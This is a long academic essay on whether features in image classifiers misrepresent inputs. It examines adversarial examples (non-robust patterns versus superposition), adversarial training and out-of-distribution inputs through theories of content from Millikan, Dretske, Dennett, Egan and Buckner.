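Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, state the attacker's problem as a search for an altered image x′ that is as close as possible to the original x and gets a different label from the network f:

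minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures the difference between the two images. Browne and Swift point out that the same calculation can produce a helpful explanation. If x is a loan application, the result might be that the bank would have lent the money had the applicant earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. They argue that this explains the decision because people understand income, whereas a list of pixel values means nothing to them.

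Attackers usually solve the problem with the gradient, but they leave the weights alone and calculate how the loss would change with each pixel. A standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

x ← Π(x + α sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))

where y is the correct label. The sign is +1 for a pixel whose increase would raise the loss and −1 for a pixel whose increase would lower it, and α is the size of the step. The function Π returns any pixel that has moved more than a small distance ε from its original value to that limit. To get a particular wrong answer, such as "horse", the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead.

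A single linear unit shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the horse feature takes in 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and computes

z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

followed by the usual replacement of negative results with zero. Half the weights are 0.02 and half are −0.02. A photograph of a cow gives z = −0.8, so the feature is silent. The attacker now raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.0002 to z, but together they add 2. The result is 1.2, and the feature fires.

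Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving z by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as the adversarial changes. This is why ordinary camera noise rarely has the same effect. If the image had four times as many pixels and the weights stayed the same size, adversarial changes a quarter as large would move z by the same amount.

According to Buckner, researchers first attributed adversarial examples to the non-linear parts of networks, then found that the problem was more the networks' near-linearity, which can let small changes accumulate through many layers. But this doesn't explain why training produced weights that make the network sensitive to these particular changes. Researchers have proposed two main answers, with different implications for what the feature represents.

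### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come from patterns in ordinary images that do predict the label. They call these patterns "non-robust features", but "pattern" is clearer because they use "feature" to mean a function of the input, not a part of the network. Many researchers at the time instead regarded adversarial examples as accidents of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

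Let g(x) be the strength of a pattern in image x, and let y be +1 for a horse and −1 for anything else. The pattern is useful if

E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, meaning that the pattern tends to be strong in horses and weak in other things. It is also robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may make:

E[min_δ y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ

with γ above zero. Suppose y · g(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can shift g by 0.5 in either direction. The pattern is useful, but in the worst case the average falls to −0.2, so the pattern now points to the wrong answer.

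To test whether networks rely on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They took an image, chose a new label for it, and perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. They then stored the perturbed image under the new label, so an image that looks like a frog might be labelled "horse". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on correctly labelled ordinary photographs.

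| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. With random labels, a perturbation might slightly strengthen some visible property of the new category, and a later analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. The fixed labeling rule makes that explanation much less plausible. If every frog is labeled "horse", a network that learns from the visible animal will call ordinary frogs horses and do worse than chance. The networks reached 43.7 percent, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

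*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. But Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit predictive patterns, and that networks trained on these did not learn to classify ordinary images.

### Interference between stored features

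The rival account starts from superposition, the overlap between the directions in which a network stores different properties. Suppose a layer's activation vector is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength with which the layer stores property i and vᵢ is that property's direction, of length one. When the next layer reads off the horse direction, it gets

v_H · h = a_H + Σ aᵢ(v_H · vᵢ)

where the sum covers every property except horse. The first term is the horse information that the layer has stored, and the second is interference from everything else.

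Suppose several hundred other directions each overlap with the horse direction by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If an ordinary photograph activates ten of them at strength 1, their effects partly cancel and the interference is typically about 0.16, so a constant of −0.5 keeps the horse feature inactive. But if an attacker raises the activations of 200 positively overlapping directions by 0.1 each, this adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.0, which is enough to activate the feature even though a_H is zero.

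Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the storage of properties as overlapping directions, makes networks easier to attack. They used small networks that had to store 100 properties in 20 units, and varied how often each property was present because networks store more overlapping directions when properties are rare. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where directions came in opposite pairs.

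Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task whose correct answer can be calculated exactly. Each input contains amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The researchers recalculated the correct answer after each perturbation and counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct one didn't. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer dimensions than classes, but none of 1,000 attempts succeeded when it had one dimension for each class.

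They also derived the most effective small perturbation for changing the answer from class j to class k:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found matched this formula with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. This match is limited evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and a method that follows gradients should roughly match it whether or not the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise warns that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause. The failure of all 1,000 attacks on the uncompressed network is much better evidence.

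The results are less clear-cut in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final scores. An attack that made one of these networks call a truck a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each attack, Stevinson and colleagues compared these side effects with those predicted from the overlap between class directions, leaving out the two classes directly involved. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The correlation covers only successful attacks, so attacks still worked on the wider networks, even though overlap between classes explained little about them. They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but isn't necessary.

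### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Gorton and Lewis think interference can also explain why networks in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues learned from images that looked mislabelled. On their view, the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images, so a network trained on them learns some of those features. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations carry predictive information, but it doesn't rule out that they change a network's output through interference.

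Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to separate the two kinds of attack. They attack one network and run the altered image through four others, trained in the same way from different random weights. If the other networks' outputs also change, they take this as evidence that the perturbation changed a predictive pattern. Otherwise, they call the image an "adversarial bug", meaning that it exploits a blind spot of one network.

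The researchers found that many of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used predictive patterns. The two kinds also behaved differently when the researchers cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured the images slightly. Images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95 percent of the time, while images they had designed not to fool other networks returned to their original label 86 percent of the time.

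This is good evidence that attacks vary, but Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks can work on more than one network by exploiting interference rather than a predictive pattern. When the properties in their artificial data were independent, different networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5 percent of attacks on one network worked on another. When strong correlations in the data made the networks adopt nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent did. So the test by Crawford and colleagues can identify blind spots of a single network, but it may count some shared interference as a pattern in the data.

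The evidence supports both mechanisms, and Crawford and colleagues suspect that real attacks lie on a spectrum between them. To judge which mechanism better explains a particular adversarial example, the training data are more useful than the attack's success on other networks. An investigator can measure how strongly the suspected pattern appears in each unaltered training photograph, check whether it correlated with the label, and trace whether features that respond to it received credit. If the perturbation instead activates a combination of features that almost never occurred together in training, interference is the better explanation.

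### Two features, two verdicts

Suppose the altered photograph of a cow contains a faint pattern that was common in training photographs of horses. An early feature responds to the pattern, and later layers use this feature for several outputs, including "horse". In training, the feature's responses lowered the loss because the pattern was present and helped distinguish several kinds of animal, so the feature's most plausible content is the pattern itself. The attacker put that pattern in the image, so the feature fires correctly. This is a case of coverage, even though people can't see the pattern.

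On Millikan's and Shea's rules, the horse feature's content depends on what made "horse" the right output in training. People chose the labels by looking at the animals, and they couldn't see the pattern. The network used the pattern to detect horses, but the label was correct because a horse was present. The horse feature therefore misrepresents the cow as a horse, although the early feature that helped activate it was correct.

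The network may also have learned from some unaltered photographs that the pattern isn't enough to indicate a horse. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust patterns can mislead standard networks on unperturbed test images. If the training set included similar images with correct labels, training penalised the horse feature for following the pattern when there was no horse.

If an investigator removes the early feature's response to the pattern, the network may go back to answering "cow", which could be misleading. The improved output is evidence of an error in the horse feature, not the early one. Harding's correct intervention has to move a feature towards the truth, and removing this response moves the early feature away from it, because the pattern is present.

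If the perturbation works through interference instead, the horse feature fires because the attacker has slightly raised many properties whose directions overlap with its own. Training left the overlap in place because it did little harm on ordinary photographs, much as evolution left the heart's noise in place. This history doesn't make responding to the combination part of the feature's function, so the feature misrepresents the cow. It can be badly wrong even if each feature feeding into it is at most slightly wrong.

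How the attack works matters most on Neander's rule, which depends on what the earlier layers responded to when training favoured them. If they responded to the pattern as well as to horse-shaped outlines, the horse feature's content may include the pattern, in which case its response to the altered cow is correct. If the attack works through interference, the response is an error even on Neander's rule, because training never favoured a response to that combination. On Millikan's and Shea's rules, the response is an error either way.

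Some overlap between features may be useful. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights tend to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. They leave open whether networks use interference constructively. If an overlap between "pony" and "horse" helped the network recognise horses during training, activating the horse feature through that overlap has a history of lowering the loss. An investigator should check whether an overlap helped in this way before treating all interference as a by-product.

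Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on apparently mislabelled images. In their training sets, a perturbed picture of a frog was labelled "horse" because it contained a pattern associated with horses. The visible animal did not determine the label, and under the fixed rule it even pointed away from the label's usual meaning. So if one of these networks has a feature that raises the probability of "horse", the feature's content is probably the pattern, and the feature is correct when it fires on a perturbed frog. A feature in a classifier trained on normally labelled images could respond the same way to the same frog and be wrong.

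### Predictive patterns that may be artefacts

A pattern can predict the label without being something people should want a network to represent. Buckner argues that the debate over adversarial examples has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise, and he adds a third category, the artefact. An artefact comes partly from the method of processing but can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of a light source's location and brightness. But the flare isn't an object in the scene, and its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light.

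His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding smooth waves together can approximate any repeating signal. If the signal jumps, the sum overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot is excellent evidence of where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal there.

Buckner allows that some patterns in adversarial examples may not be artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that people can't, so a pattern may be real even if it is invisible to us. Whether something is an artefact can also depend on its purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so Buckner would not call them artefacts.

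This distinction does not determine what a feature represents. Suppose a network learns to detect the sun in photographs, partly through an early feature for lens flares. If someone edits a flare into an indoor photograph, the flare feature fires correctly and the sun feature fires incorrectly. This is true even though the flare is an artefact, because training still favoured the early feature for responding to flares. But the fact that flares are artefacts may well affect whether the developers want to keep a network that relies on them.

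Buckner suggests using triangulation to look for artefacts, because a pattern that very different methods find is less likely to be a product of any one of them. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied partly pass this test, since networks with several different architectures could learn from them, but they do much worse when the kind of training changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets that preserve mainly robust or mainly non-robust patterns. They trained some networks on these sets with labels and others with three methods that need no labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy reached after training on the original images.

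On the Tiny ImageNet data set, networks trained with labels on non-robust patterns kept 65 percent of the usual accuracy, while networks trained to remove noise from images kept only 14 percent. On CIFAR-10, robust patterns gave at least 79 percent under all four kinds of training, while non-robust patterns fell to 31 percent under the worst. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts that suit one kind of training and are not truly useful.

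Their standard is sensible for deciding what networks ought to learn, but too strict for deciding what a feature's function is. A frog's response to small, dark, moving things would have a function even if it were useless to every other animal. Similarly, a pattern that lowered the loss of a classifier trained on labels helped to shape that classifier's features, whatever it would have done in a network trained differently.

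Buckner also proposes testing whether changing the suspected property changes anything else. He once lived near a forest where the flickering light reliably gave him migraines with visual disturbances. The disturbances predicted that he was in the forest, but treating them would not have changed the forest. An equivalent test for the pattern in the horse photographs would first require finding out whether the pattern comes from something about horses, such as the texture of their coats, or from the way people took and compressed the pictures.

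### Could the contents be purely mathematical?

These verdicts assume that features represent things like horses and patterns. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that, strictly speaking, a computational system represents only the inputs and outputs of the mathematical function it computes. On her view, a classifier represents vectors and probabilities, and "horse" is a convenient gloss people add to explain what the computation is good for.

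In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that adversarial examples are a counterexample to Egan's view. In one of Egan's cases, a person's hand overshoots a cup because the motor system has miscalculated a vector. Facchin accepts that the miscalculation can explain a pattern of failure, since the further the calculated vector is from the right one, the further the hand overshoots. He thinks adversarial examples lack such a link. The same altered image often produces the same wrong label in networks with different weights, so the failures match while the mathematical contents differ. Researchers such as Ilyas and colleagues instead explain adversarial examples by referring to properties of the things in the images.

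The results on interference weaken this argument. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same perturbations are most effective against both. Every weight can differ between the two networks, but the angles between their directions are the same. In the experiments, attacks transferred between networks more often when these angles were more similar. The angles are mathematical properties, so Egan could use them to explain why different networks make the same error without mentioning horses.

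Egan would have more difficulty explaining why it is an error. When the altered photograph activates the horse feature, the network correctly computes the function that its weights define. The answer "horse" is wrong only because the photograph shows a cow. Egan could reply that the network ought to have computed a different function, one that assigns "cow" to this image. But that function is the right one because people were using the network to recognise animals, or because training rewarded it for doing so, and both reasons involve more than numbers. Facchin's conclusion therefore seems right, although the spread of errors from one network to another is not the best argument for it.

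### Whether training can correct the feature

The standard defence against these attacks is adversarial training. At each step, a program finds the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct answer anyway:

min_θ E[max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ)]

Adversarial training resembles an experiment on a feature's content. If the horse feature stops firing on altered images of cows but still fires on horses, the two responses were separable, which fits the view that firing on the cows was a mistake. On Buckner's forward-looking rule, the correction would be direct evidence that the feature meant *horse* all along. On backward-looking rules, it is only indirect evidence, because adversarial training adds a new history in which firing on altered cows raises the loss, and the feature's content may be narrower afterwards than it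 was before.

Adversarial training may also remove a feature instead of correcting it. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to reconstruct inputs with 30 strong properties and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust patterns. Networks with ordinary training stored all 100 properties at the two settings where properties were rarest. Networks with adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting.

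The design makes this result hard to avoid. The strong properties were 30 times as large as the weak ones. At the rarest setting, an average input had about three strong properties, which gave it a length of roughly 10. The attacker could change the input by a tenth of that length, or about 1, while no weak property was larger than 0.2. A change of that size can completely overwhelm a weak property, so storing the property is of little use. Elimadi acknowledges that toy models are a limitation, but the result plausibly extends to image classifiers. The early feature for the faint pattern may disappear under adversarial training even though it never misrepresented the pattern, so its disappearance would not be evidence of misrepresentation.

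Interference seems easier to reduce without losing the features involved. Gorton and Lewis found about half as much overlap between directions in a robust toy network as in a non-robust one. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protected image classifiers well against blind spots, but larger perturbations could still exploit predictive patterns. These results are roughly what we should expect if overlap is a by-product that training can reduce and predictive patterns are part of what the network has learned to use.

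Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but this doesn't show which mechanism was responsible. Ilyas and colleagues would expect the loss because the network can no longer use some predictive patterns, while Gorton and Lewis would expect it because a network with less superposition can store fewer properties.

These experiments have a more basic problem as evidence about a particular feature, because Gorton and Lewis trained new toy networks for the comparison and Elimadi also compared separately trained networks. A robust network trained from its own random weights may have a better horse feature, but it didn't get that feature by correcting the other network's. To test the original feature, an investigator would have to continue training the original network on altered images with correct labels and follow the same direction from one update to the next. The investigator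 would also have to track the early pattern feature, since the horse feature might stop firing on altered cows only because the network no longer detects the pattern.

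## Inputs unlike anything in training

An input can also be unusual without anyone having tampered with it. The horse classifier might receive a photograph of a breed that wasn't in the training data, or an image of random pixels from a faulty camera. Both are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that was absent, or almost absent, from training. Most people would say the horse feature is right if it fires on the new breed and wrong if it fires on the random pixels. Absence from training can't explain this difference, because both inputs were absent.

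The definition depends heavily on the word "kind". Every new photograph differs from the training images in its pixels, but the new breed is still a familiar kind of animal, with hooves and a mane. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses a common formal definition, in which training inputs come from one distribution, P_train(x), and later inputs come from another, P_OOD(x), but the relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. Its examples include blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects, and new subclasses of known classes. The new breed belongs to the last group. The random pixels fit the definition if the classifier only has to say whether there is a horse, but not if it must choose among a thousand objects, because then no label is right.

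Kang and colleagues measured how unlike two sets of images are by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to the right set, from 0.5 when the sets are indistinguishable to 1 when it separates them perfectly. The classifier works from the activations of another trained network, so it can use only the differences that those activations preserve. Kang and colleagues also point out that a set can score high even if all of it comes from the training data. A collection of grey horses from the training set would be easy to tell from the full set, even though the network was trained on all of them. A feature may therefore have been shaped by training on similar inputs even when the score is high.

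### Two demands on a content

A rule for deriving a feature's content has to make that content cover horses that weren't in training, or the feature's successes with them will be luck. But the content can't cover everything that makes the feature fire, or the feature will never be wrong.

*Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) discusses a well-known version of this problem. Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, imagined a rule called "quus" that gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their sums fit both rules, but plus gives 125 for 68 + 57 and quus gives 5. Similarly, all the horse feature's successes in training fit both *horse* and *horse of a breed in the training set, or a page of random pixels*.

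The person's dispositions don't settle which rule they were following. Kripke observes that people are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic and that some numbers are too large for anyone to add. Millikan agrees, and looks for the standard in a purpose that the person need not have put into words. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. The male doesn't fly straight at the female. It turns through an angle that depends on the position and speed of her image on its retina, then accelerates in a straight line to intercept her:

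turn = image angle − (image speed ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is 30 degrees off centre and moving at 200 degrees per second, the turn is 30 − 20 − 180 = −170 degrees. This rule works because females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed. The fly inherited a mechanism that spread partly because following the rule brought males and females together, but it almost certainly doesn't represent the rule.

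A quus-like rule could add the exception that the male should stay still at one particular image speed that no ancestor ever met. This rule also fits the whole history of the species, but the exception did nothing to help the mechanism spread, so a living male that stays still at that speed has failed to do what the mechanism is for. The same reasoning extends the horse feature's content to new breeds. If training included twelve breeds, all labeled "horse", firing helped because the animal was a horse. Neither a list of the twelve breeds nor the page of random pixels adds anything to that explanation.

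### Errors with nothing broken

Dretske's strict rule allows error only outside the conditions of training, so it should work best on unfamiliar inputs, and at first it seems to. If every firing in training coincided with a horse-shaped outline, the feature is right when it fires on a new breed of horse and wrong when it fires on random pixels with no such outline.

But suppose the training set had included that page of pixels, labelled "not a horse", and the feature still fired on it after training. The outline would then no longer accompany every firing, so the strict rule would require a broader content that also covered the page. Firing on the page would therefore count as correct if training had penalised it and failed to stop it, but as an error if training had never included the page. The strict rule also allows too many contents. Every firing in training coincided with a photograph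 taken before training ended, so *horse-shaped outline in a photograph taken before training ended* qualifies too, and on that content the feature is wrong about every horse in a later photograph.

Millikan's theory allows error both during and after training, because it does not require a perfect correlation. She calls the conditions that explain a consumer's past successes "Normal", with a capital N because they need not be usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with beavers, which splash their tails on the water to warn others of danger. A splash at a certain place and time means that there is danger at that place and time. Even the first splash in a new pond has a content, because the same rule assigns one to every splash. If a beaver splashes because a branch startled it, the signal is false and the others dive when there is no danger, even though every beaver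 is healthy.

Male hoverflies make similar mistakes. According to the biologists Millikan cites, they chase pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges. A male that chases a pebble has working eyes and muscles and follows the turning rule exactly, but only a female would have made the chase worthwhile. Millikan points out more generally in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that a device may have to work in conditions that are not Normal for performing its function.

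When the horse feature fires on random pixels, it misrepresents them, even though nothing in the network is broken. Later layers use the feature to raise the probability of "horse", which helped in training when a horse was in the picture, but the random pixels contain no horse. When the feature fires on a new breed of horse, there is a horse in the picture, so the feature is right for the same reason it was right in training.

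### When the history doesn't reach far enough

Some philosophers think that a state has no determinate content once it is far from its history. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) imagines a drinks machine, built in the United States, with a device that enters a state called Q when someone inserts a quarter. Metal slugs sometimes trigger Q too, and those responses count as errors. The owners then move the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a quarter. The device responds exactly as before, but Q is now correct for quarter-balboas and a mistake for American quarters. According to Dennett, only the intentions of the device's makers and users determine which responses are mistakes.

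Dennett gives a second example, in which nobody's intentions settle what a word means. People living near a marsh call its invisible, explosive gas "glug". The only such gas they have encountered is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call that glug too. Nothing in their history determines whether "glug" means *methane* or *gaseous hydrocarbon*, so Dennett concludes that there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. Likewise, he says that when the evidence supports more than one interpretation of a function well, no deeper fact determines which is correct.

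The glug case has a close equivalent in training. Suppose the only members of the horse family in the training set were Shetland ponies. *Shetland pony*, *horse* and *member of the horse family* would then all explain why the feature's firing helped, and none of them is contrived. If the feature later fires on a racehorse, it is wrong if its content is *Shetland pony* and right if its content is either of the other two. If it fires on a zebra, it is right only if its content is *member of the horse family*. Artiga's rule, which picks the property that best explains the others, might favour one of these, but it isn't obvious which. Dennett's conclusion seems reasonable here.

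An input can be very strange without making the content less determinate. The verdict on random pixels is the same under all three candidates, because the page shows no animal. Similarly, the people by the marsh would be wrong to call a thunderclap glug, whichever gas they mean. The difficult inputs fall between two reasonable contents and are often fairly close to the training data. An investigator can therefore list the candidates that the training history supports and check whether the verdict on a particular input differs between them. If it doesn't, the indeterminacy makes no difference for that input.

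### Firings that training never penalised

A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues more directly that unfamiliar inputs can't cause errors. If none of a person's ancestors saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one as if it were a horse. The response to the cow also has the same origin as the response to any new horse, since both are side effects of responses that were useful with other animals. The commenter concludes that past selection gives no reason to call the response to the cow a malfunction.

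A malfunction doesn't need a history of penalties, though the comment is right that neither event has a history of its own. A heart that stops because of a newly invented poison has failed to perform its function, even though no ancestor encountered the poison. The past determines the condition under which earlier responses helped, and the new horse meets that condition while the cow doesn't. This reply is weaker when the history doesn't settle what that condition is, as with the feature trained on Shetland ponies.

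The commenter suggests that future selection could set the standard instead. Perhaps the mistake gets the person killed, and later generations become slightly more likely to respond only to horses. Or a friend points out the cow's horns, and the person stops making the mistake. On this view, the response was already a malfunction in both cases because it was going to be selected against. If later selection favoured responding to both animals, the commenter would call the brain region a working detector of horses and cows at night, even if it sometimes led the person to call a cow a horse.

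This proposal is looser than Buckner's, which counts only revisions that come from a system's own error correction and stay stable. It accepts any later selection, including the deaths of other people. That makes it easier to apply to networks trained on labels, but also more arbitrary. If next year's labellers mistakenly mark zebras as horses and the developers retrain the network, this year's firings on zebras will count as correct. If the developers never retrain it, no firing on random pixels can be an error. Further training is better evidence of what a network can learn to distinguish than of whether a feature is wrong now.

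### Confident answers to meaningless images

Neural networks can give very confident answers for unfamiliar images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that people couldn't recognise but networks assigned to a category. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each category, altered copies at random, and replaced the stored image whenever the network gave a copy a higher probability of belonging to that category. In one version, each image began as random pixels that the algorithm changed one by one. In the other, a small program generated each image from a formula, which tended to produce regular patterns. They tested LeNet, a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

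| Network | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Noise | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterned | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Noise | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterned | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Noise was much less effective against AlexNet, though the search still found images that the network assigned to 45 of the categories with at least 99 percent confidence. These are the best images from a long search, so the experiment shows that confident errors exist far from the training data, but it doesn't show that random pixels usually cause them.

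Many of the patterned images contained a detail typical of the category. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the networks tended to learn local details rather than the overall structure of objects. As with the hidden patterns in adversarial examples, an early feature for red stitching can be right about the "baseball" image while a later feature with the content *baseball* is wrong.

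Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the networks by adding the images to the training set under a new label, "fooling images". Retrained digit classifiers learned to recognise those images, but the search found new ones that fooled them, even after many rounds. This is awkward for the view that future selection sets the standard. On that view, each batch contained errors only because the researchers later trained against it, and the last batch, which nobody trained against, contained none, even though its images were no more like digits than the earlier ones.

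### The drift towards a default answer

Without such a search, networks often respond to distant inputs in a more predictable way. Kang and colleagues compared networks' outputs with the best answer a network could give if it ignored the input completely. They call this the optimal constant solution:

c* = argmin_c (1/N) Σ L(c, y_i)

Here N is the number of training examples, y_i is the label of example i, and L is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, c* is the frequency of each label in training. In the earlier example, with 400 horses among 1,000 images, c* gives "horse" a probability of 0.40.

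The experiments covered eight datasets of images and text and three kinds of loss, with five training runs for each model. As the test inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the outputs generally moved closer to the constant. Some of the networks predicted both a value and a variance. Their predicted variance grew as the inputs became less like the training data, as the constant solution requires, so the networks were not simply producing smaller numbers.

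Kang and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' activations. Each layer computes weighted sums of the activations it receives, then adds constants called biases. For rotated digits and noisy photographs, the weighted sums in the later layers were smaller in magnitude than for ordinary images, and a smaller part of the incoming activations lay in the directions that the weights respond to. The biases are the same for every input, so they dominated the output. When the researchers replaced the weighted sums in a late layer with zero, the biases alone produced an answer close to the constant solution. They also found the shrinking activations in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

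The gradient partly explains why the biases should be related to label frequencies. In the small classifier from the account of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score was p − 1 for a horse and p for a cow. An output bias adds directly to the score, so the derivative with respect to the bias is the same. Over the training set, these derivatives sum to zero only when the average predicted probability of "horse" equals the share of images with that label. This condition doesn't determine what the network will output when its features are inactive. Kang and colleagues' proof covers only a simplified class of networks, and it assumes that the hardest training examples have the same mix of labels as the rest.

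The drift towards a constant output has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images of digits produced larger activations than ordinary ones and moved the output away from the constant. Their network's estimates of age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when they blurred the photographs, but not when they added speckled noise. The noise increased the network's activations, and the estimates went up.

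The earlier paper *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that simple networks of a common type approach a linear function along any direction away from the origin, so their outputs can keep growing instead of levelling off. The two results are compatible if the direction of change matters. The activation grows when the input increases in a direction the weights respond to, but the biases largely determine it when the input moves into directions that have little effect on the weighted sum.

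Researchers in 2025 and 2026 used the geometry of activations to detect unfamiliar inputs. *MahaVar* (2026) starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. The last layer's activations for images of one class gather around their average, and the averages for different classes spread as far apart as possible. The activation for an ordinary horse photograph is then close to the horse average and far from the others, so its distances to the averages vary widely. *MahaVar* uses this variation to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a detector that combines an activation's length with how well its direction matches the weights for the predicted class.

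An activation can give an output little support because it is short or because it points in the wrong direction. If the horse weights have length 1, an activation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.95 to them adds 9.5 to the "horse" score. An activation with the same direction but length 2 adds 1.9, and one of length 10 with a cosine of 0.1 adds 1. A detector that measured only length would miss the last of these, because its length is normal. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that length carries useful information about distribution shift, and that many existing detectors depend on strong assumptions about the angles between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) relates the performance of different detection scores to how closely a network approaches neural collapse, so a detector that works on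 one network may not work on another.

None of these detectors identifies misrepresentation. A new breed of horse might produce an unusual activation even though the horse feature represents it correctly. A cow at night might produce an activation close to the average for horses, and the detector would then miss the feature's error. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites evidence that networks close to neural collapse can be worse at separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. That makes sense, because a layer that has discarded the differences among horses may also have discarded what distinguishes a horse from something new.

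### Telling a false firing from a default

A network can therefore answer "horse" to random pixels although its horse feature is silent. Suppose that 70 percent of a classifier's training images were horses, and that its output bias alone gives "horse" a probability of 0.70. A horse feature with activation a_H adds to the score:

z = 0.85 + 2a_H

The probability of "horse" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as before. The figures in this table are invented.

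| Input | Horse feature's activation | Probability of "horse" | Probability with the feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse of a new breed | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary noise | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pattern found by a search | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The classifier answers "horse" for all three inputs. On ordinary noise the answer is wrong, but the feature is correctly inactive. The mistake comes from the bias, which isn't a feature and carries no information about the input, because it is the same for every input. On the pattern, the feature activates and pushes the output well above the default, so if its content is *horse*, it misrepresents the pattern. Setting the feature to zero distinguishes the noise from the pattern, but not the pattern from the new breed, since the feature supports the output for both. The investigator needs to know the feature's content to distinguish those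 two.

A default can also hide an error. If the feature does not activate on another unfamiliar breed, the network still outputs "horse" with a probability of 0.70, which is the right answer even though the feature failed to detect a horse. Many cases are intermediate, because activations usually shrink gradually. If the network gives some distant input a probability of 0.80, the feature is adding about 0.54 to the score, roughly a quarter of what it adds for the new breed. Reporting that share is better than forcing the case into one of the two categories.

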